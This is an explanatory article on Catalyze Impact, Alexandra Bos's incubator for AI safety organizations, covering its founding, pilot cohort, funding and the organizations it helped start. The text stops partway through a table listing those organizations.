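# Catalyze Impact, Alexandra Bos's incubator for AI safety organizations

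## What is Catalyze Impact, and why was it started?

Catalyze Impact is a small non-profit that helps people start AI safety organizations. Alexandra Bos, then a recent graduate living in Amsterdam, started it in 2023. AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. Some of this work is technical research, such as finding ways to test a model for dangerous abilities or keep control of one that misbehaves. Other work covers security, such as protecting the hardware that AI runs on, or governance, the rules that companies and states set for the technology.

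An incubator helps people who want to found an organization. It finds them a co-founder, introduces them to experienced advisers and possible funders, and often gives them a little money to live on in the meantime. Catalyze does this only for AI safety. Eleven organizations took part in its first full programme, the pilot, which ran from November 2024 to February 2025. Longterm Wiki's *The Program*, which preserves a copy of Catalyze's programme page from March 2026, gives Catalyze's own count of about 15 organizations in total, some non-profit and some for-profit.

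### How Bos came to start it

Bos earned a degree in governance, economics and development at Leiden University College The Hague. According to Happenstance's *Alexandra Bos*, a machine-compiled profile, she wrote her thesis on scope insensitivity, the tendency of people's concern to stay about the same when a problem gets a hundred times bigger. She had led a team of 16 organizers for a year and a half at TEDxLeidenUniversity, a student-run series of talks. She had also spent about two and a half years in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with time and money.

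The model for Catalyze came from that movement. Charity Entrepreneurship is an incubator that researches ideas for new charities and then recruits people to found them. Bos applied to it and reached the last round, roughly the top 3% of more than a thousand applicants. She later described Catalyze's planned programme as similar to Charity Entrepreneurship's, and she had already borrowed most of its method for deciding what to found.

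She described that method in *Deciding what project org to start*, a guide for others facing the same choice. She began by quickly listing about 85 ideas, with a low bar for inclusion. She used a weighted factor model to cut the list to ten. This is a spreadsheet that scores each idea on criteria such as impact and personal fit, multiplies each score by the criterion's importance, and ranks the totals. Four people who knew both her and the field checked the top 30. She then spent four to six hours on each of the ten remaining ideas, looking mainly at the quality of the evidence and the most likely reasons for failure, and another 15 to 20 hours on each of the final three.

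That comes to about a hundred hours of research before Bos committed to anything, much more than most founders do. The deciding step still relied on her judgement. She left impact out of the numerical scores for her top ten ideas because she did not think she could put an accurate number on it, and assessed it in written reports instead. She also did the research alone, which she advises readers against.

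Catalyze Impact originally planned to support independent researchers, people who work alone on a grant, rather than incubate organizations. Its advertisement for a co-founder, open until 8 June 2023, proposed to help these researchers raise money, match them with mentors and peers, coach them, and formally employ them so that someone else did the paperwork. One reader listed half a dozen existing groups whose services seemed to overlap with this. Bos agreed that none of the services was new, but thought the value was in combining them for people who had already finished their training.

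Within months the plan had become an incubator for organizations, though the problem it was meant to address was still largely the same, a shortage of jobs. In June, the proposed way around the shortage was independent research, provided someone made it bearable. In a funding proposal published later that year on Manifund, a website where donors pick projects to support, Catalyze Impact described independent research as a poor fallback, "not a good option if you have a mortgage and family", and proposed creating organizations that would provide jobs.

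### The shortage argument

Part of the case for an incubator was that programmes such as MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, were training more researchers than the field had jobs for. In the June advertisement, Bos wrote that only 100 to 300 people worldwide were doing AI safety research, and blamed the lack of jobs. Those who couldn't find one could try independent research, do a PhD in some other field, or work on making AI more capable. Experienced people from other professions mostly stayed out of the field because it had few secure jobs.

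People who were hiring saw the same thing. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, a post written from inside an AI safety organization during a hiring round, estimates that the organization's rejected applicants could staff a handful of new organizations. There were fewer hard numbers. When a reader of the June advertisement asked how many MATS graduates had failed to find research posts, Bos answered that MATS was still compiling its results and that she was curious too. So in 2023 the premise rested on the impressions of well-placed people, several of whom had an interest in seeing the field grow.

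The Catalyze team did not expect existing organizations to absorb the surplus by hiring faster, because growing is hard and not always right for a given organization. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, published later by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, supports this. It cites two surveys in which AI safety organizations had the most trouble filling senior management and operations posts, such as chief operating officer. Without people in those posts, an organization cannot take on many researchers, however good the applicants are.

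The remaining option was to start new organizations, which the trained researchers were poorly placed to do. Ryan Kidd, the co-director of MATS, commented on the Manifund proposal that many of its participants wanted to found something, but that most had no entrepreneurial experience and knew few suitable co-founders. Catalyze set out to bring researchers together with people who had run companies or projects, let them test whether they worked well together, and introduce the resulting teams to donors. Catalyze's team also expected that more organizations would mean a wider variety of approaches to a problem nobody yet knew how to solve.

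The surveys that support one part of this argument cast doubt on another, because if the field lacks managers, a new organization needs them too. A commenter quoted in *Ambitious Impact launches a for profit accelerator instead* made this point about technical research, arguing that the capacity to manage research is scarce and that each new group competes with existing ones for the same few managers. The incubator avoids this problem only if it brings in managers who would otherwise have stayed outside the field. Catalyze set out to do that, and its 2023 selection criteria asked non-technical participants for about two years of project management experience and, ideally, experience running a successful company. But managing research is a narrower skill, and a good record in business does not guarantee it.

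Funders still describe a shortage of organizations in 2026. That year EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds that grew out of effective altruism, replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, and its staff wrote, "What's scarce is organizations." Their concern was more about money than about job-seekers. They cited Nan Ransohoff's estimate that wealth from AI could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, and argued that the field had too few organizations able to spend it. They also saw many courses and fellowships for developing people but much less help for starting organizations. MATS's programmes, for example, had supported 446 researchers by early 2026, according to Kidd.

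Bos's own account moved in the same direction. By September 2025, Catalyze Impact (2025) assumed in a job advertisement that funding was available and named the lack of talented founders as the bottleneck. *AI safety undervalues founders* goes further and blames the field for giving researchers and prolific writers more status than people who build organizations. All of these sources have a stake in the matter: EA Funds was asking for donations to a fund for new projects, Catalyze was recruiting, and the essay's author discloses a conflict of interest as a founder. Their agreement is decent evidence of what people who fund and start organizations believe, but weaker evidence that a new organization does more good than a new team inside an existing one.

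### Two objections from 2023

That gap was the subject of the longest public criticism Catalyze received at the start. When Catalyze Impact invited would-be founders to come forward on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety field argues in public, a commenter whom Bos addressed as Joe separated three claims that are easy to run together:

1. A very good world would have many more AI safety organizations than ours.
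2. If many new ones started, our world would be better for it.
3. Stepping in to make founding easier would improve the world.

Joe accepted the first claim and answered "maybe" to the other two. Catalyze's plan depends on the third claim, which the first does little to support. Joe still thought the programme was a good idea, and offered his criticisms as things to consider while going ahead.

The first reason for doubt is that organizations' impact can vary by a factor of a hundred or so and can be negative. An incubator's impact therefore depends almost entirely on which organizations get started, and the number of them is a poor measure of it. An organization's direction matters more than its efficiency, and few change direction later. Joe then argued that people choose crowded topics by default, because those are the topics where people already have jobs and the skills in demand. Making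 every kind of organization a little easier to start doesn't change this. Joe compared it to lowering all the branches of a tree, which still leaves people picking the lowest fruit first. An incubator would have to give the most help to the organizations that are hardest to start, for instance by spending a lot of effort on people whose ideas are hard to explain to a funder.

Joe thought it was harmful to expect founders to map out a path to impact within a few months, because original ideas take longer. Joe suggested two years of guaranteed funding as a realistic minimum for a group meant to explore.

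Bos replied briefly that some of the points were valid and that the team would take them into account. She makes the point about variation in her own guide, where she urges readers to hold out for an outlier ten times as valuable as an already good option. The programme's design fits less well with the other points. Under the Manifund proposal, research ideas are judged on whether they offer a clear path to impact, whether they can grow, and what an expert panel thinks of them. A strange but important idea would probably do badly on the first criterion. A three-month programme ending in a pitch to donors also leaves little room for slow exploration. The team did want panel members with diverse opinions, which partly addresses Joe's warning against relying on one person's sense of what matters.

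The other objection came from one commenter, who said that all the leading AI laboratories seemed to have come from attempts to found AI safety organizations, and asked whether Catalyze had a plan to avoid repeating this. Another commenter disputed the history, writing that Anthropic was openly a laboratory for building ever larger models from the start, and that DeepMind did not look like an attempt at a safety organization either. This commenter agreed that people worried about safety had supported these companies and that safety was part of the motive, but said the founders knew they were going to build the most advanced models.

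Bos replied that, as safeguards, Catalyze would select participants for their values and their focus on impact. It would also help founders choose a legal structure and write a charter that would make it harder to drift from the original purpose, and help them vet investors and board members. She asked for more ideas, and the one suggestion she received was to keep an option to buy each organization later for a billion dollars, so that its owners would gain less from making it worth more than that.

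If the corrected history is right, the first of these safeguards offers less protection. The founders it describes had safety motives and would quite possibly have passed a test of values. They differed in believing that building powerful models was compatible with safety, or even required by it, and an incubator would have to ask about that belief directly. Charters and careful choice of investors look like stronger protection, but they guard against a laboratory drifting from its original aims, and on this account the laboratories did not drift. The Catalyze team rated the risk of speeding up AI capabilities as low, which seems reasonable for most small research groups.

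### People, legal form and location

The 2023 proposal lists the three members of the first team. Bos had started the project. Kay Kozaronek had worked in business consulting, gone through MATS and co-founded Cadenza Labs, an AI safety research group. Gábor Szórád had 15 years of experience in operations, leading teams of five to 8,200 people, and had switched to working on AI safety full-time at the beginning of 2023.

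Two board members of a Catalyze Impact Foundation helped make important decisions. Stan van Wingerden was chief operating and financial officer of Timaeus, a new AI safety research organization, and Magdalena Wache was an independent researcher who had been at MATS. The advisers were Kidd, who also gave Catalyze an early grant, and Jan-Willem van Putten, co-founder of Training For Good, where he led work on European AI policy. Kidd still listed himself as an adviser in early 2026.

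Bos was still Catalyze's chief executive in 2026. Happenstance's *Mick Zijdel*, another machine-compiled profile, lists Zijdel as Catalyze's programme and operations manager, living in London. It is less clear what became of Kozaronek and Szórád. The 2025 advertisement mentions neither of them. It offers two new employees, each described as the "second or third hire", the prospect of growing into a co-founder's role, which would fit a founding team that had shrunk.

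Only the second half of Catalyze's pilot took place in London, although people often describe the organization as based there. Participants spent the first phase online and met in London in January 2025, as planned in Catalyze Impact's *AI safety incubation program applications open*. Catalyze Impact called the programme "London-based" when it introduced the eleven organizations. By September 2025, it strongly preferred new staff to live in the San Francisco Bay Area, with London or remote work as alternatives, and planned to open a US office by the end of the year and sponsor visas from 2026. The profiles from 2026 still list Bos in Amsterdam and Zijdel in London.

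It is unclear where Catalyze is legally registered. The 2023 proposal mentions the foundation but doesn't give a country of registration. For a 2025 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longterm Wiki's *General support of Catalyze Impact* lists Ashgro, Inc. as the receiving charity. This suggests that Ashgro acted as fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for a project. Such an arrangement doesn't show where, or whether, Catalyze itself is registered.

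## How does the programme work, and how has it changed?

In 2023 Catalyze planned a three-month programme for up to 20 people. The pilot it ran a year later had a shorter stay in London, and participants were supposed to choose a co-founder before arriving. By March 2026 Catalyze was offering founders individual support and gave no dates for another group.

### The 2023 plan

Catalyze Impact hoped to attract at least eight researchers or engineers and at least eight "entrepreneurial generalists", its name for people with business or project experience. In the first month, they would meet online for lectures and workshops on subjects such as research management, fundraising and hiring. They would also do assignments together, based on the lectures, to develop their plans and find out whom they worked well with. They would then spend two months in London, ideally at the London Initiative for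 Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for AI safety groups. There they would settle on their teams, start building their organizations with help from mentors and, near the end, present their plans to donors.

All applicants had to be altruistic, share Catalyze's values and be easy to work with. Researchers also needed a good academic or engineering record, a strong understanding of AI safety, an aptitude for managing research, and a proposal for an organization. Catalyze would pick out the promising proposals, then show them to its panel of outside experts. Because generalists did not need to bring an idea and the group would have eight to ten researchers, the choice of proposals would largely determine what organizations the programme could produce.

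Catalyze considered cutting the group from 20 people to 16 if money ran short, but warned that a smaller share of participants would then find a co-founder, which could greatly reduce the number of successful organizations. Going from ten researchers and ten generalists to eight of each would cut the number of possible pairs from 100 to 64, a loss of more than a third. Most of those pairs would never work, because the two people have to get on and want to found the same thing. Catalyze aimed for three in five participants to find a co-founder with whom they were still working four months after the programme ended.

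In a separate call for participants, Catalyze Impact said founders would get individual coaching and help with fundraising in a further phase after London. This support was at first a follow-up to the group programme, but it later became most of what Catalyze offered.

### Small trials in 2024

When Kidd made his early grant, he advised Catalyze to run a minimal version first, to see how good the founders and projects were and whether funders were interested. Bos was already planning something similar. The team would coach very new organizations and, separately, help people find co-founders, testing the parts of the programme cheaply before combining them.

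In the first half of 2024 the team spent a week on a product design sprint with a new organization working on evaluations, which are tests of what AI models can do and how they behave. It also held regular advice sessions for founders and introduced them to possible co-founders and funders. About 25 people came to a dinner on AI safety entrepreneurship, and about 40 came to a Q&A with three founders. Catalyze Impact counted about 130 expressions of interest in the coming programme.

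These trials showed that would-be founders wanted advice and companionship. They showed much less about whether people who met through Catalyze would form lasting teams, which was the riskiest part of the plan. In its update on the trials, Catalyze reported making introductions but did not mention any founding teams that resulted. Expressions of interest are also weak evidence of demand, since filling in a form doesn't commit anyone to leaving a job.

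The start date slipped from the first quarter of 2024 to the second, then to August, and finally to November. By the time of the update, Catalyze had raised about $130,000, half the minimum it had earlier given for a reduced programme. It called the programme it was preparing an "adjusted version" of the original.

### The pilot, from application to pitch

Applications opened in the summer of 2024 and closed, after an extension, on 8 September. Catalyze Impact was looking for people to found technical AI safety research organizations. It wanted applicants who were highly committed and thought it a priority to prevent severe harm from AI. They also needed a "scout mindset", meaning that they would look for new arguments and change course when the evidence called for it. Each applicant had to have at least a preliminary plan for an organization or be willing to join someone who did. Ideally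 they also fitted one of these profiles:

- **Technical:** research or engineering experience and a good understanding of AI safety, for instance from working in the field or completing MATS.
- **Operational or entrepreneurial generalist:** skills in areas such as finance, law or personnel, or experience of founding an organization, plus the knowledge of AI safety that an introductory course by the training organization BlueDot Impact would give.
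- **All-rounder:** a mix of technical and operational skills, with at least a reasonable understanding of AI safety.

The all-rounder was new. Catalyze's call no longer listed an aptitude for managing research among its criteria, although sceptics of new organizations think this is the skill the field can least spare. The call also didn't mention the outside panel. Catalyze may still have used both.

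Catalyze Impact says more than 200 people applied, but it has not published how many it admitted. Its post introducing the eleven organizations names 14 founders for the first ten, which gives a rough idea of the scale. Some of those founders may not have attended, though, and the list would omit anyone who left after the online phase. An exact acceptance rate would still be hard to interpret, because Catalyze had encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure they met the criteria.

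In November and December, participants worked together online on joint projects, mainly to test co-founder fit, meaning how well they work together as founders. Interviews are a poor test of this because they don't show how someone handles a disagreement or a missed deadline. Participants also used the projects to develop the proposals. Testing a partnership and an idea together saves time, but when a project goes badly, it can be hard to tell which was the problem.

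Towards the end of the online phase, participants decided whether to commit to the next phase with the co-founder they had found, and Catalyze assessed whether the pair were a good fit for it. Under the 2023 plan, teams would have finished forming later, in London. The pilot asked for a commitment before then, even though Catalyze had argued in 2023 that being together in person helps people judge whether they fit. But this arrangement let people try the programme from home, and Catalyze could keep its London places for those who had already done some work together.

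The teams that went on spent January in London, half the time originally planned. The call described this phase as further "stress-testing" of the partnership, now under the pressure of building something. Founders could bring their plans to office hours with experienced mentors and advisers. Francesca Gomez, who co-founded Wiser Human, a group that studies how to keep control of AI systems, said weekly sessions with the team and mentors gave her candid feedback she could not have got elsewhere. Founders could also ask for a stipend, which made it easier to work on the organization full-time.

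The last step was to approach donors and investors. In its invitation to join its funding networks, *AI Safety Seed Funding Network*, Catalyze promised members that they would not have to give or invest. A grant is therefore evidence that someone outside the team thought the plan was worth funding, though the plan was a few months old and Catalyze had gathered the funders for this purpose.

### How well did the matching work?

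At least seven of the eleven organizations list a single founder in their introductions, which suggests that matching co-founders was harder than Catalyze expected when it designed the programme. Either Catalyze let people go on to London alone, or some of the pairs split up before the end. Some participants also arrived with work well under way. Jonathan Happel, the founder of TamperSec, which makes hardware to protect AI chips from tampering, had been working on it full-time since September 2024, before the online phase began.

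Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau appear in the post as founders of separate organizations, both of which aimed to automate AI safety research. A little later they started Coordinal Research together, and Mehta named co-founder matching among the things that contributed directly to its founding. Their partnership is a good example of how a group programme can help, since it kept two people with nearly the same idea near each other for weeks. Both had also been through MATS, though, so they might have met anyway.

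Catalyze called for technical research organizations, but the group also included More Light, which protects people who speak out from inside AI laboratories, and AI Leadership Collective, which runs fellowships for laboratory employees. Founders could choose a non-profit or for-profit structure.

### From cohorts to individual support

In the September 2025 job advertisement, Catalyze Impact promised "multiple programs per year" from 2026, each aimed at an important gap in the field. It was hiring a programme lead to run them and a talent lead to find and select founders, both ideally starting in early November. Catalyze does not appear to have announced who took either job.

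Catalyze's offer had changed by March 2026. Its programme page, in a copy that Longterm Wiki stored on 20 March, describes the current focus as "highly customized" one-to-one support. Catalyze helps founders choose a problem to work on, introduces them to possible co-founders and experts, and connects them with grantmakers and investors. Founders still get a stipend, and they can join private sessions with people such as Jaime Sevilla, director of the research institute Epoch AI, and Eric Ho, who runs the AI interpretability company Goodfire. The page has a "Get in touch" button and lists no application deadline.

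No public source shows that a cohort ran in 2026. In June 2026, the list of Bos's posts on the Effective Altruism Forum had nothing newer than the job advertisement. *Funding*, a directory on AISafety.com, marked Catalyze as not accepting applications in the first half of the year. The site's *Founder Toolkit*, updated in late March, still described the pilot's format of co-founder matching followed by an in-person phase. By its own account, Catalyze was working with founders individually, but someone relying on these directories could easily conclude that it was between cohorts.

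Catalyze has not publicly explained the change. It may have lacked the staff to run several programmes a year, or decided that individual support works better. It counts about 15 organizations to date, roughly four more than the pilot produced. It doesn't say when it helped the additional ones, so they may not have come from the new format.

Catalyze has also hosted public conversations with founders. Its event pages list 159 attendees for *Q&A with Jacob Lagerros*, an online session with the founder of a company that secures AI data centres, and 204 for *Q&A with Dewi Erwan on AI Safety Entrepreneurship and Founding BlueDot Impact*, held in London. These audiences are several times larger than the one in early 2024, and the events let Catalyze meet future founders between programmes.

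### What individual support gains and loses

The clearest advantage of individual support is flexible timing. It can begin whenever a founder is ready and last as long as they need. A cohort requires everyone to free up the same months, which is hard for anyone with a senior job or a family. Individual support also suits people who already have a co-founder or prefer to start alone, and the pilot suggests there are quite a few of them.

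Founders can also get help earlier. In the pilot, someone in each team had to bring at least a preliminary plan. Now Catalyze offers to help founders find the most important problem they could work on, and it keeps a list of founding opportunities. This partly answers Joe's 2023 objection that an organization's direction matters most and that original directions take time to find. It also gives more weight to the judgement of Catalyze's very small team, which the outside panel in the original plan was supposed to check.

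The main loss is the pool of possible co-founders. Catalyze can still introduce a founder to someone suitable, but it has to find candidates one at a time, and each has to be free and interested at that moment. In a cohort, everyone has already set time aside, and participants can try working with several people before choosing. By Catalyze's own reasoning in 2023, fewer people to choose from means fewer successful organizations. A wide network could make up for some of this, but a couple of hundred people at a talk are not equivalent to 20 who have passed a selection process and want to start something this month.

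Founders also spend less time together now. Mehta said that learning alongside other founders made the accountability feel genuine, and Cecilia Callas, who started an AI safety communications project, credited the community as well as the advisers. The private group sessions may replace a little of this, but are unlikely to make up for the loss of a month working in the same building.

Other organizations now offer versions of both formats. GovAI's *Entrepreneur-in-Residence* (2026) describes a much longer programme for individual founders. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, gives a founder a salaried job for a year and $150,000 in seed funding from partner funders. Catalyze's page gives neither an amount nor a duration for its stipend, so it is unclear how long its founders can afford to explore. MATS uses a group format instead. It added a track for founding and field-building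 to its ten-week fellowship in autumn 2026, placing would-be founders among a large group of researchers.

The closest thing to Catalyze's original pool is an even newer two-week programme in San Francisco for 30 people looking for co-founders. On 2 December 2026, keesbrinkmans (2026) described preparing it in *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch*. The organizers designed and filled the programme in under a week, and found that recruiting and vetting participants was the hardest part. If such programmes continue, Catalyze could leave the matching to them and support the pairs afterwards. However, two weeks is a short test of a partnership, so pairs would still need something like the pilot's joint projects before they could be confident in each other.

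## Who pays for Catalyze and for the organizations it helps?

The three-month programme that Catalyze designed in 2023 would have cost $635,000, or about $32,000 for each of 20 participants. Catalyze budgeted $149,000 to house them in London for two months and $146,000 for stipends of $2,400 a month, an amount it considered low. Salaries for a team of four over eight months came to $139,000, and a 15% buffer for unexpected costs added $83,000. The remaining $118,000 was for office space, travel, lunches, guest lecturers and administration.

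The costs of meeting in person, including accommodation, offices, lunches and participants' travel, made up more than a third of the budget. If three in five participants had found a lasting co-founder, as Catalyze hoped, the programme would have produced about six pairs at a little over $100,000 each. That is about as much as a modest first grant to a new organization, and the budget included no grants for the organizations the pairs would start. The price is reasonable if the result is a good organization that would not otherwise exist, but high if the team would have formed anyway.

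Catalyze was willing to run a reduced version of its programme on $260,000 or more. Besides admitting fewer people, it could hold more of it online, shorten it to two months, or ask participants to pay for their own accommodation. The team saw a serious drawback in each option. Founders on a two-month programme would have little time to prepare for their first fundraising, which might put off senior people with a mortgage and family. Some participants could not afford London rents on the planned stipend.

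Bos reported having raised only about $130,000 by mid-2024. The 2023 budget had included a stipend for every participant, but Catalyze Impact offered pilot participants one only on request. Dividing $130,000 by the 14 founders Catalyze later named gives about $9,000 each, less than a third of the original plan. This estimate is rough, because Catalyze may have raised more money before November and admitted more people than it named. But if the pilot's budget was close to $130,000, Catalyze tested its idea without much of what it had thought would attract senior founders.

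### Grants to Catalyze

Four grants to Catalyze are known, though one of them is less certain than the others:

- $30,000 in August 2023 from Lightspeed Grants, a programme that gave money to projects like this one.
- About $16,000 through Manifund, in response to the 2023 proposal. Kidd gave $15,000 of this as a regrantor, a person who receives a budget from a funding platform and chooses which projects to support.
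- A reported $122,507 from the Long-Term Future Fund, with a date of October 2023.
- $74,000 in 2025 from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, which appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

October may be when Catalyze applied for the third grant, not when it received the money. After August 2023, Catalyze was still applying to the Long-Term Future Fund, and when Kidd made his grant, he expected it to wait some time for answers from larger donors. Catalyze cannot apply to the fund again because, according to EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*, the fund no longer accepts applications.

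The four sums come to about $243,000, well under half of the 2023 budget. This total leaves out the $130,000 from 2024 because it may include some of the same money. The first three grants total about $168,500, more than Bos reported, so she was probably counting only what Catalyze had raised for the programme. The Long-Term Future Fund's grant could account for nearly all of that amount. Catalyze may also have private donors it has not named.

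Catalyze had hoped to raise money that would not otherwise have gone to AI safety or other projects linked to effective altruism. It planned to approach wealthy individuals, the British government's AI taskforce and the usual foundations. All four known grants came from established funders of AI safety, who would quite possibly have spent the money on other work in the field. In its proposal, Catalyze rated as medium the likelihood that a donor's money would do less good in an incubator than in an existing AI safety organization.

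Two of the four grants may also have both come from Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* that it included $9.62 million of Lightspeed's grants in its 2023 total at his request. If Tallinn paid for Catalyze's Lightspeed grant too, he has provided $104,000 in total, over two-fifths of the known funding.

None of the four grants came from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest donor, although Catalyze was also applying to it in 2023. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a regularly updated list of funders, lists Coefficient Giving's 2025 donations at $400 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's at $35 million.

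### Why Kidd gave money

Kidd explained his decision in more detail than any of Catalyze's other funders did. Bos had told him that $5,000 would keep the team going for a month. He gave enough for three months, which he thought would be plenty of time to hear from a larger donor and plan a small trial. The Lightspeed money might run out before then, and he did not want Catalyze to fail because of a short gap in funding.

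He also agreed with the basic idea. Besides creating jobs for MATS graduates, new organizations could build up the testing and auditing of AI models and pursue research ideas that existing groups neglected. He saw openings for government-funded and commercial safety work and wanted competent people with the right motives to take them. He knew of nobody else about to start such an incubator.

His doubts were mostly about the team. Bos and Kozaronek had little experience of founding or growing organizations, and none of the three core members seemed to have much experience of awarding AI safety grants or deciding which problems deserved priority. Kidd thought Szórád's business background helped, and he and van Putten could advise on choosing applicants, but he still recommended finding another adviser who had made grants in the field.

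He also thought the incubator might help projects that did more to advance AI capabilities than safety, a risk that readers on LessWrong had raised too. He wanted Catalyze to consider this when selecting participants, and ideally to find an adviser experienced in judging research with both safe and dangerous uses. Finally, he wasn't sure enough senior researchers were ready to lead new organizations, so he advised Catalyze to start small.

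Kidd disclosed several conflicts of interest. He was an unpaid adviser to Catalyze, Kozaronek had attended MATS, and many of Catalyze's future participants would probably be MATS graduates. MATS stood to benefit if its graduates founded successful organizations, because funders might judge MATS partly by what its graduates achieved. Kidd was also a co-founder and board member of LISA, where Catalyze hoped to hold the programme. He took no income from LISA or Catalyze.

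All of these connections gave Kidd reasons to want Catalyze to succeed. He was willing to publish his doubts, which makes his assessment more credible, but the plan and the team have both changed since. He knew Kozaronek best and relied on Szórád for business experience, and it is unclear whether either is still at Catalyze. Vincent Weisser, who left an enthusiastic comment on the same proposal, also based his confidence on knowing Kozaronek. Kidd has stayed on as an adviser, so he presumably thinks the organization is worth his time, but a donor can no longer learn much from his 2023 reasons for trusting the team.

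### The 2025 recommendation

The Survival and Flourishing Fund helps Tallinn decide where to donate. In 2025, twelve evaluators estimated how much good each applicant could do with successive amounts of money, since the first $50,000 often does more good than the next. Tallinn similarly estimated the value of trusting each evaluator with more of his money. Software then used these estimates to simulate many ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn could adjust the results.

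In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's evaluators worked in three tracks. Six were in the Main Track, which covers all of the fund's aims, and three each were in the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. In its description of the 2026 round, the fund says the Freedom Track is for preventing concentrations of authority and using AI to make people freer, and the Fairness Track is for using AI to empower the disempowered. The fund also averaged all the evaluators' estimates to calculate what a simulated evaluator would recommend.

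Catalyze's entire $74,000 came from the Freedom Track. The Main Track, the Fairness Track and the simulated average evaluator all recommended nothing for Catalyze. The Survival and Flourishing Fund warns that evaluators often recommended applications outside their own track, so the grant doesn't necessarily mean the fund saw Catalyze as a project about freedom. The three Freedom Track evaluators recommended about $14 million in total, several times what the fund had expected, and more than a dozen other organizations also depended entirely on their recommendations.

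The six Main Track evaluators recommended nothing for Catalyze, but they may have liked it and preferred other uses for the money. They weren't opposed to all training programmes, since they recommended $289,000 for MATS. The fund also marks any recommendation that an evaluator wants to disown publicly, and nobody did this for Catalyze. The zero from the simulated average is harder to dismiss, because it uses all twelve evaluators' estimates. The process favours applicants that excite at least one evaluator, and Catalyze seems to have done that without winning broad support.

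Catalyze had already received $40,000 of the $74,000 as a Speculation Grant, an advance that also guarantees an applicant a place in the round. Nearly every application the fund evaluates has received one, so the advance shows little beyond Catalyze having passed the first filter.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), one of the Freedom Track evaluators, also wrote about Catalyze under his own name in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, a guide for private donors. He wrote that its application was "solid all around" but that he could not say why this team in particular should run an incubator. He gave Catalyze his lowest confidence rating, but he leaves out organizations he considers poor choices and describes low confidence as "still high praise".

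Mowshowitz listed Catalyze among "talent funnels", programmes that bring people into the field. His main hesitation was about all such programmes, and he asked why the field needed more of them when so many good organizations were already short of money. He was more open to an incubator than to most of the others, because a new organization good enough to fund can attract money that would not otherwise have come. He also recognized that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic might soon have much more to give away, which would make additional organizations more useful. The case for funding Catalyze therefore depends heavily on whether good organizations or donations are scarcer. In 2025 Mowshowitz still thought donations were.

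Mowshowitz had given talent programmes low priority during the 2025 round, so one of the other two Freedom Track evaluators may have been keener on Catalyze than he was. The fund does not publish what each evaluator recommended. Mowshowitz cites Timaeus and Carma as part of Catalyze's track record, but cautions that it is hard to know what would have happened without the incubator. Timaeus is a weak example, since it already existed in 2023, when its chief operating officer sat on Catalyze's board.

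Mowshowitz estimated that Catalyze could use between $250,000 and $2 million, at least three times the $74,000 that the fund recommended. In September 2025, Catalyze advertised two jobs that paid about $75,000 to $150,000 each, so $74,000 would not quite have covered one salary for a year at the bottom of that range. Catalyze needed other donors to fill both jobs and run several programmes a year.

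The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to announce its next main-round recommendations in September 2026. Past recipients had to apply again and could expect different evaluators, so the 2025 result did not entitle Catalyze to further support. Catalyze has not said publicly whether it applied.

### First money for new organizations

In 2023 Catalyze thought there was a medium to high chance that many of its organizations would fail to have a big impact, and named a lack of funding as one possible reason. New teams can struggle to get money from the larger funders. To apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, a non-profit must have charity status or a fiscal sponsor, and a company must be incorporated and have a bank account. A full round takes six to eight months, although most successful applicants get an advance within a month of approval.

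Catalyze's answer was to gather its own donors and investors. In December 2024, Catalyze Impact invited people to join two networks:

| | Seed Funding Circle | Investor Network |
|---|---|---|
| Supports | New non-profits | New companies, usually with no earlier investment |
| Open to | Individuals and organizations able to donate at least $15,000 a year | Venture capitalists and angel investors able to invest at least $20,000 a year |
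| Typical need | $50,000 to $300,000 | No figure given |
| Proposals per round | Three to six | No figure given |

Catalyze expected to hold two rounds a year in each network and asked members to spend two to ten hours on each round. Most proposals would come from its own programme. Members were free to give nothing, so the thresholds indicate how much they could afford to give rather than how much they had committed. Catalyze was still recruiting members during the pilot, and asked them to sign up by 10 January 2025 for a round in early February.

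Members who give the minimum of $15,000 a year could not support many organizations. Ten of them would together give $150,000, enough for three proposals needing $50,000 each, but six proposals needing $300,000 each would require $1.8 million. The circle therefore needs some members who give far more than the minimum, or founders who can raise the rest elsewhere. Catalyze says three of the pilot's organizations received a total of about $315,000 through the circle, more than the known grants to Catalyze itself.

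Circle members can choose what to fund or leave the decision to independent regrantors who know the field. Leaving it to regrantors helps donors who want to support AI safety but can't judge a technical research plan. It also adds a check on Catalyze's enthusiasm for the teams it has trained, though the strength of that check depends on who the regrantors are. Kidd, for instance, has the expertise and has worked as a regrantor on Manifund, but his ties to Catalyze and MATS would make him a weaker check.

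Catalyze wanted investors who cared about AI safety, but it also appealed to their commercial interests. It quoted a projection that the market for AI assurance, technology that helps people use and govern AI safely, would reach $276 billion by 2030. Even if the projection is right, it is little evidence that a particular start-up will earn money by reducing severe risks. Customers may pay mainly for protection against everyday failures, and a company that needs revenue will tend to build what they pay for. A non-profit doesn't face this pressure, but it has to ask donors for more money when its first grant runs out.

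Two rounds a year suited the pilot, whose teams all finished at about the same time. They fit less well with the individual support that Catalyze was offering by 2026, because a founder who becomes ready just after a round could wait nearly six months for the next one. Catalyze can still introduce that founder to donors directly, but the donors would then judge the proposal without others to compare it with.

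## What became of the organizations it helped to start?

Three organizations raised money through Catalyze's Seed Funding Circle. By mid-2026, Coordinal Research, which two pilot participants formed, was winding down, and Luthien's founder had left its main project to a for-profit successor. The third, Wiser Human, was applying for larger grants in 2025. Its later history is not established, nor is that of most of the other organizations Catalyze helped to start.

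Catalyze Impact introduced the eleven organizations in early 2025 with these plans:

| Organization | Founders | Aim | Legal form | Money sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiser Human | Francesca Gomez, Sebastien Ben M'Barek | Test safeguards on AI systems | Probably non-profit | $400,000 |
| Unnamed company | Jacques Thibodeau | Automate AI safety research | For-profit | $400,000 |
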